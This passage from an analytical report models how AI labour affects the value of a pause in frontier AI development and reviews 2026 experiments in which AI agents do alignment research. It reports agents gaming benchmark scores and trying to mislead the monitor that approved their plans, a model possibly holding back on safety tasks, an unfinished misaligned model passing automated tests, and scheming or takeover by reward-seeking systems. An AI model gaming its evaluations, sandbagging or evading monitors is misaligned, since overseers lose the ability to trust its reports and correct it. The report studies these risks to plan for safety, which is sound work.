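The commenter also worried that a halt would become harder to verify as software improved, but feared it would collapse as a result. Both views could be right if a short halt came first, while verification is easiest, and slow, supervised development followed. The commenter thought a short shutdown to prepare for a controlled takeoff was reasonable, and the *AI 2040* agreement opens with a year without new training runs for much the same purpose.

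## How AI labour changes what one calendar month is worth

The plans give the length of a slowdown in calendar months, but a slowdown lowers the risk through the research that people and AI systems finish during it. Multiplying converts one into the other:

research done = calendar months × speed-up

The speed-up is the number of research-months, or months of unaided human research, that the team completes in one calendar month with AI labour. Alder's speed-up of four, an invented figure, turned a five-month pause into 20 research-months, and a sixth month would have added four more. A real speed-up will probably be well below the speed at which the AI systems themselves work.

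### From fast workers to fast research

Let f be the share of the work that AI cannot hasten, counted in the unaided team's time, and let k be the factor by which AI hastens everything else. Work that would take the unaided team a month now takes f of a month for the slow part and (1 − f)/k of a month for the rest. The speed-up is one divided by that total:

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much extra processors speed up a program when part of it has to run on a single processor.

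Redwood Research suggests that expert-level systems might run more than thirty times faster than people, so k = 30 is a reasonable value to try. If AI cannot speed up a fifth of the work (f = 0.2), a month's work takes 0.2 + 0.8/30 = 0.227 months, a speed-up of 4.4, and three calendar months give about 13 research-months. If AI cannot speed up a twentieth of the work (f = 0.05), the speed-up is 12.2 and the same three months give about 37. The table shows the research-months from a three-month slowdown for a wider range of values.

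| Share AI cannot hasten (f) | k = 10 | k = 30 | k = 100 | Unlimited k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 90 | 300 | No limit |
| 0.05 | 21 | 37 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6 |

With f = 0.2, a three-month slowdown can't give more than 15 research-months, however much AI labour is available, because the slow fifth of the work would then fill all three months. Making the systems faster, from k = 30 to k = 100, adds only about one research-month. Cutting f from 0.2 to 0.1 adds about ten, and two more months of slowdown would add nine.

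The formula assumes that the slow part and the rest happen one after the other. In practice they overlap, since a six-week training run delays nobody if the team has other useful work to do meanwhile. Only waiting that the team can't fill with useful work should count towards f, so a well-organised team will have a smaller f than a list of its slow tasks suggests.

### What makes up the slow part

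Nobody has measured f for alignment research as a whole, although experiments on AI systems doing such research give some idea of which tasks belong in it. David Demitri Africa sorts alignment tasks by how soon AI can do them and puts well-specified technical work first, such as implementing a published method, running a standard test on a new model, or proving a lemma whose proof strategy is already clear. Africa expects AI to do nearly all of this work within 6 to 12 months. What remains in f is mostly waiting, checking and working out what to try.

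Long training runs are the clearest example. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a developer run more experiments at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten each one. Suppose Alder wants to know whether a new training method keeps a system honest throughout training, and one full run takes a month. A three-month slowdown then allows three rounds of trial and correction, however many AI researchers design them.

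Computing power is another limit, because AI researchers run on the same chips that their experiments need. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power on experiments and 10% on final training runs.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate how far extra research labour can make up for scarce computing power. Their baseline model finds that it can do so quite easily. When they account for the growing size of frontier experiments, they find that extra labour achieves little without more chips. Their data were poor, so both results are uncertain. Extra labour may speed up alignment work on small models even when computing power is scarce. It would probably help much less with work on how the most capable systems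 acquire their aims, which needs frontier-scale experiments.

Human checking also counts towards f as long as people don't trust the systems. If checking a result takes an hour and producing it without AI would have taken five, checking is a sixth of the work and the speed-up can't exceed six. Alder can reduce the human checking by having some AI systems check others, but that only helps if the checkers are not scheming too.

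### Serial and parallel research time

The last component of f is ideas that depend on earlier ideas. The best-known argument that alignment has many of these is *A note about differential technological development* (2022), by Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares imagines that aligning human-level general AI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 are parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are four separate serial pieces of 25 years each, which extra people can't shorten because each step must finish before the next begins. If the AI were 26 years away, research that brought it two years closer would be fatal, even if it completed all 900 parallel years, because the AI would arrive a year before the serial pieces could be finished.

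The numbers are only illustrative, and Soares says the real picture is more complicated. Soares expects observation of existing systems to be mostly parallel, because many people can watch and test at once. Finding the right concepts for thinking about minds looks more serial. Soares argues that mathematics and physics often build on subtly wrong concepts until a new generation learns them well enough to see past them. A field that needed three such changes could not complete them in five years, however many researchers it had.

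Soares was writing about human researchers. AI labour can add more workers, which helps only with work that can be done in parallel, but it can also add faster workers, which shortens serial work if the steps consist of thinking. At thirty times human speed, 25 years of thinking takes ten months. Experiments between the steps would limit this speedup. If the work had 20 serial steps and each ended in a one-month experiment, the experiments alone would take 20 months.

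Speed may also fail to replace the new generation. Trammell notes that copies of one AI model have highly correlated biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. If Alder's systems all share a subtly wrong concept, running more of them reproduces the mistake. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but a company in a five-month pause would have to do it quickly.

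Readers of Soares's note disagreed about how much of alignment work has to be done serially. One observed that all its examples come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering is much easier to divide up, as rapid technical progress in wartime shows. Another replied that alignment isn't a well-specified engineering problem yet, so someone must invent the framework before a very large number of engineers could work on it in parallel. A third questioned whether success needs a complete theory. A practical craft that works on AI systems of roughly human ability might be enough, if those systems then help extend it to the next level of systems before anyone builds them. This idea is close to the hope behind a handoff. It shortens the serial chain at each step but requires the craft to stay ahead of capabilities, which the reader thought would probably take an agreement not to build systems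 nobody knows how to align.

Even where work can be done in parallel, quadrupling the number of strong alignment researchers might not finish any single line of work four times sooner, because they often start new lines instead of joining existing ones. More lines are still useful if a few are worth far more than the rest. One reader simulated this case and found that the value of the best line rose roughly in proportion to the number of lines tried. But each line still takes a minimum time to pay off, and AI labour can shorten that time only as far as the line's serial steps allow.

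### What economists' models say about bottlenecks

Trammell argues that the standard economic models leave out this limit on dividing work. They assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are, but two teams that find the same idea contribute only one. Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let many researchers work at once without duplicating each other's work. In the resulting model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records immediately. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this, followed by a new ceiling.

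The size of the gain is unknown. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents a well-defined problem for a fixed period, and seeing at what team size extra agents mostly repeat others' work. Running the same test on an alignment problem would help estimate k, at least for problems with a clear measure of progress.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a range of tasks, some of which only people can do. If no task can stand in for another, research can never go faster than 1/f times the human pace, the same ceiling as in the simple formula. Tadepalli allows for partial substitution, as when a laboratory makes up for poor judgement about which experiment to run by running many. The ceiling then becomes f^(−1/(1 − σ)), where σ measures how easily tasks substitute for one another and zero means not at all. With Tadepalli's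 value of 0.61 for σ and f = 0.2, the ceiling rises from 5 to about 62. Reaching it would take unlimited AI labour, but the model gives a speed-up of about 19 when AI labour is only thirty times the human staff.

That is more than four times the simple formula's 4.4, so the formula may be too pessimistic, depending on what work people are still doing. Extra AI work can partly replace human judgement about which experiments to run. It is much worse at replacing human checks on systems that may be scheming, because extra output from those systems only gives people more to check.

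Tadepalli's model also separates two kinds of AI progress. Better capability lets AI do more of the tasks, which lowers f. Better efficiency gets more AI labour from the same chips on tasks that AI can already do. Neither can replace the other for long. A pause stops general capability from improving, so f stays roughly where it was when the pause began, unless Alder trains its systems in particular skills that safety work needs. Making the systems more efficient would still help, but only up to the ceiling. This strengthens the case for pausing late, when f is smaller.

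Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help unevenly. If research needs two processes and AI improves only one, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost, and the initial burst of progress fades. They suspect that AI will help most where results are easy to verify, as in making a system run more cheaply, and less in designing new architectures. Many alignment results are hard to verify.

These models describe research on making AI more capable, so applying them to safety research is an extrapolation. They bear more directly on how fast capabilities would advance without a slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the recent gain at about 9% a point, compounded, because engineers at the AI developer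 Anthropic reported getting four times as much done with AI and the models of the period span 16 points. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, but Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is rising. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. A company planning a slowdown should therefore prepare both for a capabilities race in which progress accelerates this way and for one in which it does not.

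### Whether safety or capabilities gains more

AI labour speeds up both alignment and capabilities research, so the relative size of the two speed-ups matters as much as either one alone. In a LessWrong discussion, one commenter estimated what would happen to a company that never slows down and always spends 5% of its resources on reducing takeover risk, beyond any safety work that pays for itself commercially. The commenter kept that share fixed to isolate the effect of AI labour.

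The estimate for the period before the handoff runs as follows:

1. Systems able to take over all safety work arrive in late 2030. AI that outperforms the best programmers arrives a year earlier, and AI that triples the pace of AI research labour arrives a year before that.
2. Safety research runs 2.5 times faster than without AI in the earlier of those two years and 4 times faster in the later one. Two calendar years therefore hold 6.5 years of research.
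3. Without countermeasures, the systems that take over the work have a 40% chance of scheming. If they scheme, the company loses.
4. The work might still fail without scheming, for example because the systems have poor judgement on questions nobody can check.

The commenter puts the chance of failure in this period at about 25% if the company spends its 5% well, and about 70% if it spends it as companies would by default. The factors behind the lower figure multiply to nearer 30%, and the commenter later called one factor behind the higher figure too pessimistic. Even so, the amount of AI labour is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how well the company uses it. With k at 30, a speed-up of 4 corresponds to an f of about 0.22.

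After the handoff, the trusted systems must align their successors while the other 95% of resources go to improving capabilities. The commenter supposes that they succeed if they get 20 years of serial work from more than 100,000 AI researchers before systems appear that are three large steps more capable (measured in standard deviations). At 40 times human speed, 20 years of work takes six months. The commenter thinks it 65% likely that the more capable systems would appear sooner than that, which looks bad for safety. But the researchers improve along the way, and the commenter guesses that they are effectively 3 times faster after one step and 10 times faster after two. That cuts the time needed to about 18 days and raises the chance of success to about 80%. If their speed rose in sudden jumps instead of smoothly, they would need about 39 days.

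The commenter calls this modelling crude and oversimplified, and the result is fragile. Another participant pointed out that the commenter had earlier spoken of a million AI researchers working for 100 years each. The commenter replied that the difference was within the margin of error. But needing 100 serial years instead of 20 would lengthen the 18 days to about three months. By the commenter's own probabilities, the chance of success would then be between 35% and 80%.

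The slow part of the work matters here too. If the requirement is 20 years' worth of finished research, rather than 20 years of AI working time, and 5% of the work can't be sped up (f = 0.05), the fortyfold speedup falls to less than 14 and the six months become almost a year and a half. The optimistic result therefore holds only if the trusted systems spend almost no time waiting for slower steps.

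The participants also disagreed about whether AI labour would favour capabilities. They agreed that capability researchers currently get better feedback, largely because they can work on existing systems. Human-level systems would remove most of that advantage, but schemers would still hide from safety researchers, a problem that capability work doesn't have. The other side replied that much alignment research does not need real schemers, since researchers can work on methods for supervising strong systems, on reading a model's internal workings, or on containing models trained to misbehave. Capability research will also have slow work once it turns to skills that take a long time to show.

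Another suggestion was that the speed-ups in alignment and capabilities research are probably linked, because both depend on how well small experiments and theory predict the behaviour of large systems. If they predict it poorly, both kinds of research will be slow, and capabilities will take longer to become dangerous. The link could fail if intelligence has a simple core that someone could find largely by reasoning, since capabilities would then advance quickly while alignment stayed hard.

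### How large a gap the slowdown has to close

Suppose the next step in capability takes 12 research-months of capability work, and making that step safe takes 24 research-months of safety work (both figures are invented). Without AI labour, the safety work would finish 12 months after the capability work, so the company would need a 12-month slowdown. With AI labour, the gap in months is 24 divided by the safety speed-up, minus 12 divided by the capability speed-up.

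| Safety speed-up | Capability speed-up | Months until safe | Months until capable | Slowdown needed (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

If AI labour speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, safety research still lags behind, but by less calendar time, and one month of slowdown can do what used to take twelve. If safety research speeds up much more, the company needs no slowdown for this step, and an extra month adds little. Slowing down matters most for safety research that AI speeds up less than capabilities research, although each month then yields only four research-months of safety work instead of twelve.

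In that case Alder alone could just cover the five-month gap with its six-month lead, keeping one month in reserve. If the safety speed-up were 3 instead of 4, the gap would be seven months and Alder's lead would be too short. With k at 30, a speed-up of 4 corresponds to an f of about 0.22 and a speed-up of 3 to about 0.31, and nobody can yet estimate f precisely enough to tell which speed-up to expect.

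## What experiments show about AI systems doing alignment research

Several experiments from 2026 give a first idea of which alignment tasks belong in the slow share, f. They tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, writing and running programs and searching the web. The agents did well when a computer could score the result, but badly when the result was a research paper that experts had to judge.

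### Ten failures that benchmarks can score

The most detailed of the successful experiments comes from an Anthropic team. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model train bad behaviour out of other AI models. They chose ten kinds of behaviour that public tests already measure, including sycophancy (giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees), deception (stating under pressure what the model's other answers show it knows to be false), power seeking, and jailbreaks (disguised requests that get a model to help with something harmful). The agents worked on small models that anyone can download, with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

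For each failure, four AI systems first surveyed the published remedies. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing how it performed. If a monitoring system approved the code, the agent had about 30 minutes on one AI chip to train the model. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent began again. A run typically produced about 150 scored methods.

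Chen and colleagues measured success on each benchmark (a standard test with a fixed way of marking) as the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

On each benchmark, a method was scored by the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed, so raising a model from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, counted as half. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that did nothing for one benchmark therefore scored zero overall, even if it closed 90% of the gap on the others. The agents never saw the test questions, and they were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

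The agents found a method that worked for each of the ten failures. Anthropic reports that these methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents did not know about. Most of the improvement held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI system invents scenarios and tries to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

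The methods may have reduced the models' general ability. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but each test had only a few hundred questions, so a drop of 11 to 13 points could pass. With the reported methods, the models scored lower on following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but a drop in all ten cases probably isn't.

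### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose remedies for the same benchmarks. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen's team implemented each idea and ran training with it three times. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

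Anthropic does not call this a direct comparison, because the human researchers submitted a written proposal and never learned how it scored, whereas the agents could keep revising theirs. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. Researchers at the leading laboratories, with more time and more at stake, might have done better than the people Chen's team recruited.

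On deception, the size of the agents' lead over human researchers depends on the comparison. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. But the human figure is an average over six people's ideas, and the best agent method was only 20% better than the best human one. Both of those methods used the same basic idea of training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure. The agents' advantage seems to have come mostly from refining an idea many times.

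A company in a slowdown would also have that advantage, at low cost. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $128, not counting the chips for training, while an idea that takes a human eight hours could cost $1,200.

The team then tested whether people could improve the agents' results by choosing their starting ideas. Agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, because the agents had drifted back to similar methods after about 20 attempts. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used one published technique. This is the narrowness Trammell warned about when many workers are copies of one model. It did no visible harm here, where the published techniques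 were sound, but Alder's agents might have to work on problems for which the standard approach is wrong.

### How far to trust a score

In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues had a team of agents try to make a model resist instructions hidden in documents, and scored the team on a single benchmark. The team's winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second benchmark for the same weakness, and on a third it made the model worse (−11.9%). Three larger teams worked on jailbreaks with one benchmark each, and almost none of their gains carried over to the benchmarks they hadn't worked on. Some of the highest scores came from methods that also made the model refuse harmless requests.

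The main results therefore depend on someone having already built several good, varied benchmarks for each failure. Building them for scheming would be much harder.

Even with several benchmarks, models with higher scores were not always safer. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places on the leaderboard. Petri's scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Hidden instructions |
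|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the benefit came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. Further search raised the benchmark scores but barely changed the audit results. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question, since they tested only four methods for each of two failures. The benchmarks may have been too limited to guide further safety gains, or the models may have been too small and the training too short to get any safer. If the benchmarks were the limit, new benchmarks would be more useful in a longer slowdown than more hours of searching.

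An agent can also raise its score by cheating. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which nine copies of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, worked on weak-to-strong supervision. In this problem, a weaker AI model labels the training examples for a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The score is zero if the stronger model does no better than the weaker one and 100% if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. According to Jengar (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, the agents reached 97% in five days, while human researchers reached 23% in seven, and the agents' 800 hours of work cost $18,000. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, reports that the agents also found ways to game the score.

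The experimenters could score the results only because they had the correct answers, which nobody would have for a system that really was smarter than its supervisors.

In the later experiment, Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor read all 1,601 of the agents' attempts and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. In ten it built training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the system that approved its plans (some attempts did more than one). Only one cheating attempt got into the top three on its leaderboard. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but it warns that this might not be true of future models. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying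 hard to avoid detection.

### Training a stronger model than itself

After a handoff, AI systems will have to align successors more capable than they are. In an early attempt at this, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 a version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

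The result is striking for so little data, but Opus 4.8 is only slightly stronger than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 against 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The unfinished model had also already had some training on alignment data. Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve the Petri score, so Petri was not the independent check it had been for the small models. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains would last through the long further training that makes a model good at other tasks.

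It's also unclear how much a good audit score proves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an unfinished model that was severely misaligned, which Anthropic's automated alignment tests failed to detect. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The unfinished model was very willing to join in a simulation of that attack. An agent training the model to improve its score on Anthropic's tests would have had nothing left to fix.

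### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model, Opus 4.8, a different kind of task. They worked with two research teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave an agent the central question of each paper, and members of the original teams graded its answer as they would a conference submission. One question, about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when a model built for tables of data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional money for AI chips, and open web access.

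The agents did all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. The papers got a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

The graders thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas. But the agents dropped those hypotheses after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data that couldn't show whether they were right. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but committed to a direction after five. The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and the reviews raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. Both agents responded by adding caveats rather than starting again with a new approach. They finished with more than half of their model budgets unused, although they knew their papers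 fell short of the standard.

To check that the result didn't depend on one model or set of tools, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It made most of the same mistakes, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

Two papers are far too few to show how often agents would fail at such work. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. The agents had days for questions that had taken people months, and they had to hand in a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. But neither rejection was close, so a friendlier grader would probably not have changed the outcome. The team plans to repeat the experiment with stronger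 models.

Both studies used Opus 4.8, so the difference in results comes mostly from the task. In the scored experiment, leaderboard scores showed how good each attempt was. An agent that gave up too early on a good idea lost one attempt in 150, and another agent could pick the idea up. In the open-ended experiment, a single agent had to decide which findings mattered and when to start over, and it got no reliable signal when it decided badly. The standard was also higher, because writing a paper good enough for NeurIPS is harder than outscoring a proposal written in a day.

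*Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) found that people still played a pivotal role when agents did AI research, especially in choosing ideas. Human ideas didn't help the agents in Chen's experiment, but those agents started with benchmarks that people had already chosen and checked, whereas the October study was about creating benchmarks. If both results hold, people are needed most for deciding what to measure. The October study also found that agents weren't good enough at locating where another agent had gamed its score, which is bad news for a company that hopes to save human checking time by having AI systems check each other.

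### The laboratories' own measurements

AI companies have also begun to publish figures on how much their own researchers use agents. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028 it wants an automated researcher, which, as Fortune (2026) describes it, would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. The intern's tasks are closer to Chen's experiment, while choosing research questions is closer to what the agents in the Kirgis study did badly.

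By the middle of August, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 standard workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Before June the figure was below one. Each researcher was running more experiments than ever before, though the company's computing power had also grown a lot. Over the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks, so agents completed fewer than half of all such tasks alone. Very little of the agents' output went into high-level planning.

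None of these figures measures the speed-up from the previous section. An agent's running time doesn't show how much of its work anyone used, and OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than such measures suggest. The hours people spend steering agents also count towards f, and OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. Because the figures cover the whole research organisation, they don't show whether safety research gains as much as capability research.

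Anthropic has warned, without publishing a measurement, that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The newsletter writer Zvi quotes the warning in *AI #193* from Anthropic's amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. The wording implies that Anthropic did not think it had met the definition yet. Companies list possible risks in these filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the word "imminently" is weak evidence about timing.

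Outside estimates have moved in the same direction. Zvi, in *AI #194*, reports that many forecasters brought their dates forward after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a report on how much AI was speeding up AI research. Kokotajlo's baseline now puts the intelligence explosion in 2027. Zvi thinks this is a real risk but that people have changed their forecasts too much. He also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. That would matter a lot for the plans, but we can't tell from the claim alone whether the model is bad at the work or holding back.

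### Whether the unscored work can be automated safely

Much of the alignment work that a handoff depends on has no score. Examples are deciding whether a test for scheming would fool a schemer, whether a result on small models applies to a much larger one, or whether a pile of separate findings adds up to a case for trusting a system. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call such tasks fuzzy and say that many of them are hard to supervise. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents does the research needed to align the next one, and they describe three ways it could fail:

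- The agents are scheming and sabotage the research.
- The agents and the human researchers find no solution, and know it.
- The research looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, and the developer goes ahead with false confidence.

Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on the last of these because it can happen even if no system is scheming. It also changes how much extra time helps. A developer that knows it has no solution can use another month to keep looking, but one with hidden errors in its research has no reason to ask for more time. If it gets another month anyway, the agents may add more work that rests on the same mistakes. The month would help only if people spent it trying to prove the existing results wrong.

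Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He thinks that "we have a real shot" but that there are many ways to fail. His intermediate goal is an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, because people may not be able to create enough skilled labour in time without one, especially if AI progress is fast. He would start by automating empirical research, where experiments show whether an idea works and people can judge the results fairly well. This could then make conceptual research easier to do and to check. He thinks the main ways the plan could fail include scheming, the difficulty of judging the work, and a shortage of time and resources.

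The experiments only partly support the first step of this route. Fixing failures that already have benchmarks is a narrow kind of empirical research, and the agents in the Kirgis study did not answer its questions, which were also empirical. No experiment has yet tested the next step, in which automated empirical work makes conceptual work trustworthy.

Sceptics doubt that step for a reason that would still apply to better agents. In one critic's version, as Carlsmith restates it, a system that has learned to seek reward may produce good-looking work until it can get more reward by taking over. Developers can correct other mistakes by penalising them, but they can't penalise a takeover after it has happened. On this view, the problem would spoil alignment research while leaving AI useful for many other jobs. In reply, Carlsmith grants that his analysis could go wrong if today's training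 methods prove too weak to automate sophisticated work in general, since the methods that replaced them might break his assumptions.

A reader of the essay argued that capability research gets clearer feedback than alignment research. A company can ultimately tell whether its capability research worked from its revenue, or from how many chips and how much electricity the world produces. The only final check on alignment research is human judgement, which may be wrong. People can also try again after a failed attempt at better capabilities, but might not be able to after a failed attempt at alignment.

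Chen and colleagues share part of this worry. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour, but some serious failures may appear only when a system works for days at a time, and observing them could take many long runs. They expect alignment research to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capability research. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, AI systems may also become better at capability research than at alignment research, because developers increasingly train them on tasks whose answers a computer can verify.

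If so, Alder would need a longer slowdown. How much longer depends partly on how many of the unscored questions people can turn into scored ones before the slowdown starts, because the agents are already good at scored questions.

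## Moving computing power and staff from capabilities to safety

When Alder stops building stronger systems, it can move the researchers and chips it used for that work to safety. So far, this report has valued an extra month as if the staff and computing power working on safety stayed the same. Adding to them could matter more than the length of the pause, provided that safety research can use the additions.

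### What ten times the computing power is worth

Suppose Alder spends 50% of its computing power on serving customers, 45% on developing stronger systems and 5% on safety (invented figures). During a three-month pause, it moves the 45% for stronger systems to safety. Safety research then gets half of Alder's computing power for three months, as much as it would get in 30 months at 5%.

It won't produce 30 months of results. Researchers run their most promising experiments first, so the extra chips go to weaker ones, and they can't design many later experiments until the earlier ones finish. A simple way to allow for this is to let output grow with a power of the computing power:

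equivalent months = months of pause × (new share / old share)^a

The table gives the equivalent months from a three-month pause, where an equivalent month is a month of safety research at the old share of resources. Research output is proportional to computing power raised to the power a. If a = 1, doubling the computing power doubles the output. If a = 0.5, output grows with the square root of the computing power, so ten times the chips give 3.2 times the output, and the three-month pause is equal to about nine and a half equivalent months.

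| Safety's share during the pause | a = 1 | a = 0.75 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 12 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 30 | 16.9 | 9.5 | 5.3 |

Nobody has measured the exponent a for safety research, and it probably varies a lot between projects. If a is about 0.5, a three-month pause with computing power and staff moved to safety produces as much safety research as a nine-month pause without the move. This matters to a company that can't extend its lead.

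Diminishing returns are also a reason to move some computing power to safety early. Under the square-root rule, raising safety's share from 5% to 10% increases its output by 41%, while taking those five percentage points from capabilities research slows it by only about 6%. Alder could do this long before any pause.

Research needs people as well as chips, which is one reason to expect something like a square root. If the two matter equally, and doubling both doubles the output, then doubling the chips alone multiplies it by √2. Moving staff along with the chips therefore helps. Suppose Alder has 100 safety researchers and moves 200 capabilities researchers to the team, each of whom gets half as much done as an experienced colleague. The team's effective size doubles, and the three months are worth 3 × √(10 × 2), or about 13 equivalent months. If the newcomers were as productive as the experienced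 researchers, the figure would be about 16.

Near human-level AI, chips can also supply some of the research staff, because AI systems that do research run on them. The value of a could come close to 1 for work that AI systems do well, but it would be close to zero for work that has to wait for a person to check it, and the freed chips would then mostly stand idle.

### Chips, people and experiments

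Half of Alder's chips serve customers, whose payments fund the rest. Moving those chips to safety work would reduce revenue, and a company with public shareholders would have to explain the loss. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, wrote in August that OpenAI's pause that month would probably have moved its share price sharply if it had been a listed company. A rough test came later, when Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and announced a delay to its next model on 30 November. The shares rose about 7% that morning. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes that an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the delay. Anthropic's products also stayed on sale throughout, so investors have yet to face a pause that takes chips from customers.

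Some of the freed computing power would go to monitoring the systems that use it. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds an overhead of roughly 20% to the inference it monitors (inference is running a trained model, as opposed to training it). If Alder's safety research were all monitored inference, about 42 of its 50 points would go to research, and the 9.5 equivalent months would fall to 8.7. OpenAI says the overhead varies widely between kinds of work.

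Moving people is harder than moving chips. Capabilities researchers know how to train models, which is much of safety work. But judging whether a test would fool a scheming model takes different experience, and newcomers need direction from people who have it. Companies can lose those people when they need them most. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) names four senior staff who had left OpenAI by the time it announced its August pause, including its head of safety systems and a former leader of its safety teams.

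A company could also run out of good experiments. For each failure in Chen and colleagues' study, the agents' training runs used about 75 chip-hours, which a cluster of 10,000 chips supplies in under half a minute. Even if we add the chips that ran the agents, such work couldn't occupy half of a leading company's computing power.

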